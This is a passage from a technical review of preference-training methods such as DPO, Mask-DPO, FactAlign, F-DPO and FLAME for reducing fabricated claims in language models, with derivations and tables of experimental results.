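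Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to information in the training texts that the model didn't have. The damage may have been so much greater with DPO than with SFT because the DPO loss increases whatever separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. In every pair, only the preferred answer had the kind of specific detail that comes from having a document at hand. The model had no document to consult at test time, so it could reproduce the specificity but not the facts. Preference training can thus repeat the fault it was supposed to correct in demonstrations.

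When the same model writes both answers from the same prompt, neither answer can draw on a source unavailable to the other. The preferred answer can still contain a lucky guess, such as the right birth year for someone the model barely knows, and training on that pair will then encourage guessing. As Goldberg argued, however, training discourages guessing over time.

In the pilot, training on self-written pairs gained only 3.7 points over the corresponding SFT model, compared with 19 points for Tian and colleagues' biographies. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of test people, since Tian and colleagues picked well-known individuals, while Lin and colleagues deliberately included obscure ones.

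In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it 177 questions on topics absent from the training data and measured the share of sentences in its answers that an automatic annotator judged free of fabrication. The original model scored 49%. Training on pairs of its own answers raised this to 78%, and training on pairs written by another model, InternLM2 7B, raised it to 59%. Training on pairs whose preferred answers Llama wrote with a reference document in the prompt lowered it to 39%. The model trained this way wrote nearly twice as many correct sentences as the original (877, up from 461), but nearly three times as many incorrect ones (1,347, up from 476).

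Research on models that process images as well as text also supports using a model's own answers. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that a model's most common fabrications remain the most common after training on pairs from other sources. DPO only reweights what the reference model already produces, and if those fabrications never appear among the rejected answers, training doesn't directly make them less likely.

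The second reason concerns preferred answers that the reference model would almost never write. According to *P²-DPO* (2026), the log-ratio for such an answer grows without limit, and the pair stops influencing training. This can't be true at the start, when the ratio is 1 for every answer, but it soon becomes a problem. Suppose the model's own answers have log-probabilities around −200, and the preferred answer starts at −600. Once training has lifted it to −550, the log-ratio is 50. With β at 0.1 and the rejected answer unchanged, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.01, even though the model still has practically no chance of writing the preferred answer.

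In one experiment, however, preferred answers written from retrieved documents led to higher factuality than self-written ones. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on 10,000 pairs in which the rejected answer was always an ordinary answer from the model, then tested it on biographies of the same 183 people as Lin and colleagues. FActScore rose from 36.8 to 50.2 when the preferred answers were biographies written from retrieved documents, and to 53.9 when their system also checked each sentence against retrieved evidence and corrected it before writing the next. FactTune, with self-written pairs, reached 45.4.

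The starting models may explain the disagreement. A chat model already writes long, detailed biographies, so training on preferred answers based on documents may have added little detail. Those answers may even have been shorter than its usual ones, in which case DPO would have trained it to write less, and precision would have risen. Kang, Ni and Yao compare the trained models only by FActScore, without counting claims, so their results can't show whether this happened. The two experiments that did count claims both found a large number of false ones, so self-written pairs are the safer choice for now.

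### Choosing which answers to pair

FactTune uses every pair, including many in which the two scores barely differ. Automatic scores for single answers are noisy, so some of those pairs will have the wrong answer marked as preferred. A developer can set a minimum gap between the scores, or use only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Lin and colleagues compared such rules in their main experiment, which used four answers per prompt from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The win rate is against the same model trained on ordinary helpfulness preferences.

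| Rule for forming factuality pairs | Pairs | Win rate | FActScore on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest precision | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9 |
| All pairs with precision at least 0.2 apart | 5,126 | 50.7% | 45.0 |
| Highest against lowest on a sum of helpfulness and precision | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1 |

The choice of rule made almost no difference to accuracy, even though the last rule produced nearly twice as many pairs as the first. Helpfulness fell slightly as the number of pairs grew. At least in this setting, a few clear comparisons worked as well as many weaker ones.

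Length matters more. In the earlier scoring example, precision favored answer B, with 8 claims, over answer A, with 20. If most pairs favor the shorter answer, the model can lower the loss by writing less, without getting better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem. A developer can prevent it by pairing only answers of similar length, so that A would be paired with another answer of about 20 claims. This requires more samples. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and ended up with 3,700 pairs.

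Lin and colleagues controlled for helpfulness instead. Under the first two rules in the table, they also discarded any pair whose helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This probably removed many pairs that matched a full answer with a curt one. Training on the factuality pairs alone made the model's biographies about 5% shorter, but made its answers on two other sets of factual questions about a fifth longer. Factuality training therefore doesn't have to produce short answers.

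Developers also have to choose which prompts to use when fact-checking the model's answers. Gu and colleagues compared two training sets of 2,682 questions each. The set with one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69%, and the set with three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65%, so covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one.

### Judging sentences instead of whole answers

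Even in carefully chosen pairs, the preferred answer usually contains some false sentences and the rejected answer some true ones. An answer's probability is the product of its sentences' probabilities, so each answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum with one term per sentence. DPO pushes up every term for the preferred answer and pushes down every term for the rejected one, whether or not the sentence is true. If the preferred answer has four true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has two true and three false, DPO pushes three of the ten sentences the wrong way, raising the false sentence in the preferred answer and lowering the two true ones in the rejected answer.

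Gu and colleagues remove those three from the sum. In Mask-DPO, an annotator labels every sentence, and the loss becomes

L = −E [ log σ( β M₁ − β M₂ ) ],

M₁ = sum of log( π(sᵢ | x, s₍<ᵢ₎) / π_ref(sᵢ | x, s₍<ᵢ₎) ) over the **correct** sentences of the preferred answer,

M₂ = the same sum over the **incorrect** sentences of the rejected answer.

Here *sᵢ* is a sentence and *s₍<ᵢ₎* is the sentences before it. Training raises the probability of true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of false sentences in the rejected answer. It does not target the other sentences. Each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples for a prompt. Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the preferred answer contains nothing correct or the rejected answer contains nothing incorrect.

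On the 177 test questions, ordinary DPO with the same annotator raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 49.2% to 68.4%, and the mask raised it further, to 77.5%. The sentence counts suggest where the extra gain came from:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4 |
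| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6 |

Ordinary DPO removed many false sentences and a few true ones. With the mask, the model wrote about 100 more true sentences than with ordinary DPO, which is expected because training no longer penalizes true sentences in rejected answers. However, the same annotator labeled the training data and graded these results. When graded by FActScore, which was not used in training, the model improved by only 6 points instead of 28, and the mask still beat ordinary DPO, but by 2 points instead of 9.

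A sentence is also still a coarse unit, because many sentences mix true and false claims. A single label for such a sentence trains the model in the wrong direction on some of those claims or doesn't account for them.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, do without pairs. They use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. This makes it easy to apply to sentences, because a sentence in one answer usually has no counterpart in another. Let r(y) be the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and z₀ the model's average divergence from the reference model. KTO assigns each answer a value,

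v(y) = λ₁ σ( β (r(y) − z₀) ) if the answer is good,

v(y) = λ₂ σ( β (z₀ − r(y)) ) if it is bad,

and minimizes the average shortfall from the maximum value, λ₁ − v(y) or λ₂ − v(y). A good answer has to become more probable relative to z₀, and a bad one less. Huang and Chen add a sentence-level version, fKTO, which treats each sentence as a small answer to the prompt plus everything written before it. The full loss is

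L = L_KTO + λ L_fKTO,

with λ set to 2. A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. A false sentence in a good answer therefore gets a push downward from the sentence term, whereas Mask-DPO leaves it alone.

A whole answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and this threshold largely determines what the model learns. An answer with 80% precision passes only if it has at least 71 supported claims, or about 88 claims in all. The starting model, Gemma 2B after SFT, averaged 67. The published results look consistent with this target, though the test prompts also asked for as much detail as possible. The last column below is an estimate from the averages in the two columns before it.

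| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B after SFT | 61.7 | 77.4% | 66.8 | 15 |
| with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135.1 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B Chat | 80.0 | 71.9% | 121.5 | 34 |
| with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 132.6 | 29 |

Gemma's F1@100 rose by 25 points mainly because its answers contained twice as many claims. They also contained nearly twice as many unsupported claims. Llama 3 already wrote long answers, so it had less to gain from adding claims, and its precision improved more.

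Huang and Chen trained Gemma in three rounds, sampling and checking new answers from the latest model before each round. F1@100 was 77.1 after one round, and extra passes over the same data made the model worse, which suggests that pairs or labels made from a model's earlier answers soon become outdated as it trains. In single-round training, leaving out the sentence-level term lowered F1@100 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Leaving out the general helpfulness preferences they had mixed in lowered F1@100 to 61.3, no better than before training, and the model began to repeat itself. Amatya and colleagues later confirmed a gain of 2.7 points for the released model, but found a loss of 2.6 points when they retrained it without the general data.

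### Correcting pairs that someone else has made

Many developers already have large collections of preference pairs, but the people or models who chose the preferred answers sometimes favored a confident falsehood. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, repairs such collections and works on whole answers, so it needs much less labeling than Mask-DPO or FactAlign.

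Each answer gets a label *h*, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains fabrication. If the preferred answer is fabricated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. Let *m* be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and let Δh be the rejected answer's label minus the preferred answer's. After the swaps, Δh is 1 when only the rejected answer is fabricated and 0 otherwise. The loss is

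L = −E [ log σ( β (m − λ Δh) ) ].

When Δh is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When Δh is 1, the model has to separate the two answers by an extra λ to reach the same loss. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 for their main results. If β is 0.1, such a pair starts with almost twice the gradient weight of an ordinary one and keeps that weight until *m* approaches 100, while an ordinary pair has almost no weight left at 50. The labels compensate, at least crudely, for DPO not accounting for the size of the accuracy gap, but the model may move much further from the reference model.

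The researchers started from a public collection of about 80,000 pairs, had GPT-4o-mini label the answers, and added answers with deliberately inserted errors. They trained seven open models on the resulting 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then graded new answers from 0 to 10, and an answer below 5 counted as fabricated. For Qwen3 8B, the share of fabricated answers fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% after ordinary DPO on the original preferences. The λ term accounted for most of the reduction. The share was 15.0% without the swaps and 28.0% with the swaps alone.

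Ordinary DPO increased fabrication in five of the seven models, which supports the claim that general preference data can favor falsehoods. F-DPO led to less fabrication than ordinary DPO in all seven models, and less than the untrained model in all but Gemma 2 2B, where fabrication rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

F-DPO succeeded with these pairs even though they didn't come from the models in training. That doesn't contradict the case for self-written answers, because the experiment graded each answer as a whole. Such a grade can stay high while the answer gains a few invented details, which is the damage Lin and colleagues found by counting claims. GPT-4o-mini also both labeled the training data and graded the results, although its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human ones on a sample. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, provided a more independent check. Qwen2.5 14B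 picked the one true answer from several options 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50.0%. That shows better recognition of true statements, which is easier than writing a biography without inventing details.

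## What preference training can and cannot repair

Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers can cause, or fail to fix, at least three faults that lead to false statements. The model may habitually guess, as in the biography of Maja Jager, where it probably never had the facts and made some up. It may have poor recall, so that it usually can't produce a fact it learned in pretraining when asked. Or training on new facts may have damaged its knowledge of an old one, so that it now gets wrong a question it used to get right.

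A fact-checker gives a low score in all three cases. How well a reward can fix the error depends largely on whether the model still sometimes answers correctly.

### The best result a reward can achieve

DPO and most online methods share the goal of a high reward without straying far from the reference model. For a single prompt, training should choose π to maximize

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

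To prove the ideal solution given earlier, write it as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the goal gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

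Suppose β is 0.5, a correct answer or an abstention has a reward of 1, and a wrong answer has a reward of 0. Training then multiplies the weight of correct answers and abstentions by exp(2), or about 7.39, and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. If the model starts at 30% correct, 60% wrong and 10% abstaining, the new weights are 2.22, 0.60 and 0.74, which add up to 3.56. Dividing by that total gives the first result below. The second model starts with no correct answers.

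| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes correct, before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Sometimes correct, after training | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| Never correct, before training | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Never correct, after training | 0% | 55% | 45% |

Preference training changes the probabilities of answers the model can already produce. With β at 0.1, the second model would abstain more than 99.9% of the time, but it would still never give the correct answer. If it had never abstained before training, every answer would get zero reward and training would change nothing, which is why Goldberg suggests first adding some demonstrations of "I don't know". In a long answer, leaving out a doubtful claim can serve the same purpose as abstaining.

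The choice of rewards also matters. Correct answers and abstentions receive the same reward here, so the first model keeps its ratio of three correct answers to one abstention whatever the value of β. If the reward for abstaining were 0 instead, that model would end up 76% correct, 21% wrong and 3% abstaining, and the second model wouldn't change.

This is an idealization. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one question can help or harm the answers to others. A language model never gives text a probability of exactly zero, although raising an answer's probability from one in a million to seven in a million makes no practical difference. DPO also learns from a limited number of sampled pairs, so it may stop well short of the optimum.

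### How closely real training follows the formula

*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test. Its method, PKUE, uses short questions with one right answer instead of requests for biographies. GPT-4 wrote the questions from popular entries in a Chinese online encyclopedia, and about 181,000 remained after filtering. The model answers each question eight times, a second model compares the answers with a reference answer, and DPO trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A question that the model gets wrong all eight times yields no pairs, so training uses only facts that the model can sometimes produce.

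Zhang and colleagues then had Qwen2 7B answer 500 questions from outside the training set eight times each, before and after training.

| Correct answers before training | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 160 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 1 of 8 | 38 | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| 2 of 8 | 31 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| 3 of 8 | 25 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 of 8 | 30 | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| 5 of 8 | 21 | 62.5% | 70.8% |
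| 6 of 8 | 29 | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| 7 of 8 | 39 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| 8 of 8 | 127 | 100% | 98.0% |

Accuracy on questions that the model had missed in all 8 attempts rose only to 3.4% after training. Zhang and colleagues read this rise as a sign that training helps the model find new correct answers, but its true accuracy on these questions may have been around 3% all along. A model that gets a question right one time in ten will still miss it in all 8 attempts 43% of the time, and the set probably included some questions like that.

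The gains in the middle rows are modest. Where the model had been right half the time, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 7.4 in the worked example. These questions were not in the training set, so the figures measure how much of the effect carries over to new questions. The odds may have risen much more on the training questions.

Gu and colleagues argue that Mask-DPO changes the knowledge inside a model. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before and after training, and kept the most accurate one. If training only made good answers more frequent, they reasoned, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts, as earlier researchers had found in mathematics. With one attempt, the untrained model scored 48% and the trained model 71%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model still trailed, 81% to 94%.

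But the gap shrank from 23 points to 13, and reweighting alone can leave a gap at 256 attempts. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 turns up at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. If training multiplies its weight by 7.39, it turns up 85% of the time. The annotator that picked the best answers had also labeled the training data, so the experiment is weak evidence that training added or corrected any knowledge.

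Using preferred answers from outside the model doesn't overcome the limit either. Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-4's reference answers with wrong answers from Baichuan1, a Chinese chat model, and trained Baichuan1 on the pairs. Its accuracy on the test questions fell from 48% to 5%, whereas it rose from 48% to 58% when both answers came from the model. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar failure with biographies based on retrieved passages.

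### Facts that the model stores but can't recall

Preference training can repair more errors if many of them concern facts that the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text, getting them right more than half the time. Two questions asked about the fact in the article's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

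GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet the strongest models couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but could recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Nearly all the models also found reverse questions harder than direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. This suggests the models had stored the connection and had trouble producing it.

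These results are encouraging but incomplete evidence that preference training can correct a model afterwards. A fact that the model gets right 40% of the time counts as "not known" here, and a reward could easily raise that rate above half. But the same category includes facts that the model never produces without the article in its prompt, and these would never appear in a preference pair. Calderon and colleagues expect further training to improve recall, but they tested existing models and trained none themselves.

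They also found that models can recover missing answers by writing out their reasoning first. Models designed to reason this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Once the correct answer appears among the samples, a reward can make it more likely.

Smaller models store fewer facts for preference training to recover. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter model 23%. Most experiments on factuality preferences use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which probably lack many of the facts that people ask about. A reward can at most teach the model to leave those facts out.

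### Facts that fine-tuning has damaged

Kaplan and colleagues, who blame this damage on interference between similar facts, offer a simple model of how it happens. The network links its internal representation of each subject, *k*, to the direction in its output that stands for the answer, *u*. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* to a question about an existing subject *h* by

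η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, because the two cities have similar representations. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece's score passes Italy's.

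The researchers also repeated their invented-places experiment with four sets of 10,000 names, ranging from random identifiers to close imitations of real place names. In that order, the average similarity between the model's representations of these names and of real cities before training was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. After training, accuracy on familiar facts held out from training had fallen by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

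But the habit of guessing also seems to be real. When Becker and colleagues limited the demonstrations to what the model knew, it declined to write many more biographies, almost all of them about people for whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up. Interference between facts doesn't explain why the model declined in just those cases.

If interference is the cause, a reward that discourages guessing addresses the wrong problem. Rewarding accuracy could still help if the old answer remains nearly as likely as the one that replaced it, because the model would then sometimes produce it. Kaplan and colleagues allow that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the model, with only their retrieval disrupted. But their accuracy figures don't show how often the model still gives the old answer, and a developer can't easily collect preference pairs for every fact that training might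 have disturbed.

The penalty in preference training also helps little here. Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage with a similar penalty, but theirs kept the model close to a copy made before it learned any new facts. In preference training after SFT, the reference model is usually the fine-tuned model itself, so the penalty keeps the model close to an already damaged version.

Prevention looks easier. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, the model learned the question-answering format and almost none of the new facts. Its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary training. They then fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset:

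| Training on Alpaca | Accuracy on held-out facts | Preferred rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| SFT with the penalty | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| SFT on attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

(AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of answers to general instructions.)

Ordinary SFT left the model only 2.6 points below where it started, although it had scored higher partway through. Ordinary instruction data may therefore do less damage to stored facts than experiments that deliberately teach thousands of new ones. The penalty more than offset the 2.6-point drop without lowering answer quality.

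### Whether the repair carries over to other topics

No developer can build preference pairs for every question that users will ask, so the training has to generalize to questions it didn't cover. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. They tried DPO and four related algorithms, then tested the models on 44 other biographies and on three different tasks: open-ended explanations, questions with a false premise (such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize), and short factual questions. The table shows the DPO results in percent, with FActScore in the first two score columns and accuracy in the others.

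| Model | Training pairs | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Biographies and single facts | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
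| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Biographies and single facts | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

Training on biographies raised both models' scores by about 5 points on biographies and by 2 or 3 points on open-ended explanations, but made both models worse at short questions. Llama 3 also became much worse at spotting false premises.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to training that barely changed the models' responses to other kinds of prompt. They compared the words the trained Llama 2 model chose with the words the original model would have ranked highest. On open-ended explanations, training had changed about a third as many choices as on biographies. That fits the small gains on explanations but not Llama 3's 27-point drop on false premises, since a model that had hardly changed would not have lost so much.

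Their remedy, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single facts. They extract the atomic claims from the biographies and repeatedly ask the model whether each one is true. When its answers conflict, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. These are the facts that reweighting can affect, because the model already answers correctly some of the time.

Adding about 2,000 such pairs raised both models' averages over the four tests under all five algorithms, by 0.1 to 9.5 points. Under every algorithm, however, scores on open-ended explanations rose for Llama 2 but fell for Llama 3. With DPO, Llama 3's average also remained below that of the untrained model (76.2 against 78.2).

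The choice of training topics affects how far the gains spread. Gu and colleagues had found that covering more topics worked better when they compared two small training sets, and they also tried larger sets. Each additional 2,682 questions raised the score by about 6 points if the questions were on new topics, and by about 4 if they were on topics already covered. Both ways of adding questions ended with the same set, three questions on each of 2,682 topics, and a score of 78%.

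Training on topics close to the test topics helped most, but only when the researchers measured closeness with the model's own representations. Training Llama 3.1 on the nearer topics gave 73%, and training on the more distant ones gave 69%. With another model's representations, the difference was less than a point, about the same as between two random groups. Kaplan and colleagues found that damage spreads between similar representations, and these results suggest that improvements may spread in the same way.

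Gu and colleagues also tested the model on biographies, a type of answer it had not trained on. FActScore rose from 30% to 39%. The average number of false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The training mostly carried over as a tendency to leave claims out, although the model omitted false claims more often than true ones.

Training on short, precise questions may improve factuality more evenly across tasks than training on long answers. After PKUE training on 24,000 Chinese questions, Qwen2 7B improved on all seven benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 58.8% on new questions of the same kind and from 52.8% to 54.5% on TruthfulQA, which is in English. Averaged over six of the benchmarks, Qwen2 gained 2.2 points and Baichuan1 gained 3.9. When the researchers reproduced FactTune, which trains on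 long answers, Qwen2 gained 0.2 points and Baichuan1 lost 0.7.

None of these benchmarks counts the false claims in a long answer, which FactTune is meant to reduce. PKUE also treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that the questions come from popular encyclopedia entries, which the models have probably seen. For obscure subjects such as Maja Jager, the same rule would not reward the model for saying "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong.

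## Combining factuality preferences with preferences for helpful answers

Developers usually train models to give clear, complete and relevant answers with helpfulness preferences, for which a person or a model picks the more useful of two answers. A fact-checker doesn't measure those qualities, and factuality preference pairs can conflict with helpfulness preferences when a developer trains on both.

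### Why the two preferences conflict

In the earlier scoring example, the short answer B had higher precision than the longer, less reliable answer A. A judge of helpfulness would probably prefer A because it gives more information and looks more complete.

The grading instructions used for FLAME suggest why a judge can overlook the errors. Lin and colleagues had a model award an answer one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, being clear and well organized, and showing expert insight without padding. None of these criteria explicitly requires the answer to be true, so the invented biography of Maja Jager could have scored well.

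A model can do well on helpfulness and still make many false claims. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained on its own private data, won 66% of comparisons with a model they had trained for helpfulness, yet its biographies averaged 43.6 false claims and only 23.4 correct ones. Conversely, Huang and Chen point out that a model could achieve very high precision by making only the one statement it is most confident about.

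Factuality and helpfulness don't always conflict, because a model that knows the details can give them without losing accuracy. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) compares two correct statements, that Barack Obama was born in the United States and that he was born in Honolulu, Hawaii. The second is more informative. When models were trained to favor answers that were both correct and informative, both accuracy and informativeness improved. The conflict is sharper for long answers about subjects the model knows only partly, because each added detail is more likely to be wrong.

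### How FLAME builds and mixes the pairs

The full FLAME method also replaces some of the demonstrations. But Lin and colleagues tested its preference stage separately on a model trained on ordinary human demonstrations, which is the situation of a developer who wants to keep expert answers. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant. They also included 1,630 examples of grading, so that the model could later judge its own answers. The preference stage then had seven steps:

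1. Have Llama-2-Chat 70B write 20,000 new prompts.
2. Ask the fine-tuned model whether each prompt calls for factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't.
3. Sample four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the fine-tuned model grade each answer three times for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and average the grades. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a helpfulness pair, unless they tie.
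5. For fact-seeking prompts, also measure each answer's factual precision. One 7-billion-parameter model splits the answer into claims, and another checks them against ten Wikipedia passages.
6. Pair the answers with the highest and lowest precision. Discard the pair if their helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5.
7. Train with DPO on both sets of pairs.

Suppose the four answers about coffee received these scores:

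| Answer | Helpfulness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.33 | 0.55 |
| D | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| E | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| F | 2.33 | 0.75 |

The helpfulness pair would rank C above F. The factuality pair would rank D above C, and the filter would keep it because the two answers differ by only 0.33 in helpfulness. If F's precision were 0.90 instead, the factuality pair would rank F above C, the reverse of the helpfulness pair. The filter would discard this factuality pair because its answers differ by 2 points in helpfulness.

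The procedure produced 18,454 helpfulness pairs and 3,315 factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues drew equally from the two sets during training, so the loss was in effect

L = ½ L_help + ½ L_fact,

where each term is the DPO loss averaged over one set. If they had simply pooled the pairs, factuality would have had a weight of about 15%. Training ran for 500 steps of 64 pairs each, or 32,000 draws in all. On average, the model therefore saw each factuality pair almost five times and each helpfulness pair less than once.

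The fact-checker used to create these pairs was weak. Lin and colleagues compared its ranking of a set of answers by number of errors with a ranking based on human annotations. The Kendall correlation was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about two-thirds of answer pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.31 with the 70-billion-parameter model as the checker, and 0.25 when checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims.

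### What the combination costs

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 Turbo compare answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The win rates below are against the model trained on helpfulness pairs alone, which scores 50% by definition. The other columns give the average number of correct and false claims per answer on 183 biographies, the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts, and 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from the FAVA collection.

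| Preference pairs | Win rate | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| Factuality only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Both | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more helpful than it was after SFT. Its win rate rose by 13.7 points, about 60% of the gain from helpfulness pairs. A developer who trains only for accuracy therefore gives up about 40% of the gain that helpfulness pairs would provide.

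Average answer lengths, probably in characters, help explain these win rates:

| Preference pairs | AlpacaEval, all | Biographies | AlpacaEval, factual | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 897 | 1,221 | 969 | 912 |
| Factuality only | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 | 1,104 |
| Helpfulness only | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 | 1,540 |
| Both | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 | 1,422 |

People and language models tend to rate longer answers higher. After training on factuality pairs alone, the model's AlpacaEval answers were 29% longer than after SFT but 21% shorter than after helpfulness training. Length may therefore explain some of its gain over SFT and some of its deficit relative to the helpfulness-only model. Length can't explain why the mixed model matched the helpfulness-only model, since their answers were equally long.

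The mixed model's lead of 1.7 points could be due to chance, which can move a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction with 805 prompts. The result is better read as showing no measurable loss of helpfulness, but Amatya and colleagues did find a loss when they repeated the full method.

Adding factuality pairs to helpfulness pairs reduced false claims by 13% to 17% on the three sets, and reduced correct claims by at most 4%. But most of the reduction in false claims only offset errors that helpfulness training had added. Compared with the SFT model, the model trained on both made more false claims in biographies, about as many on the factual AlpacaEval prompts, and 10% fewer on FAVA. Training on factuality pairs alone had reduced false claims by 11%, 34% and 38%, respectively.

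Combining the two kinds of preferences preserved helpfulness much better than it preserved the reduction in false claims. Longer answers are probably the main reason, because they leave more room for both true and false claims. The amount of training may also have contributed, since every run had 500 steps and the mixed model therefore received half as many factuality updates as the factuality-only model. However, it also received half as many helpfulness updates as the helpfulness-only model, with no measurable loss of helpfulness.

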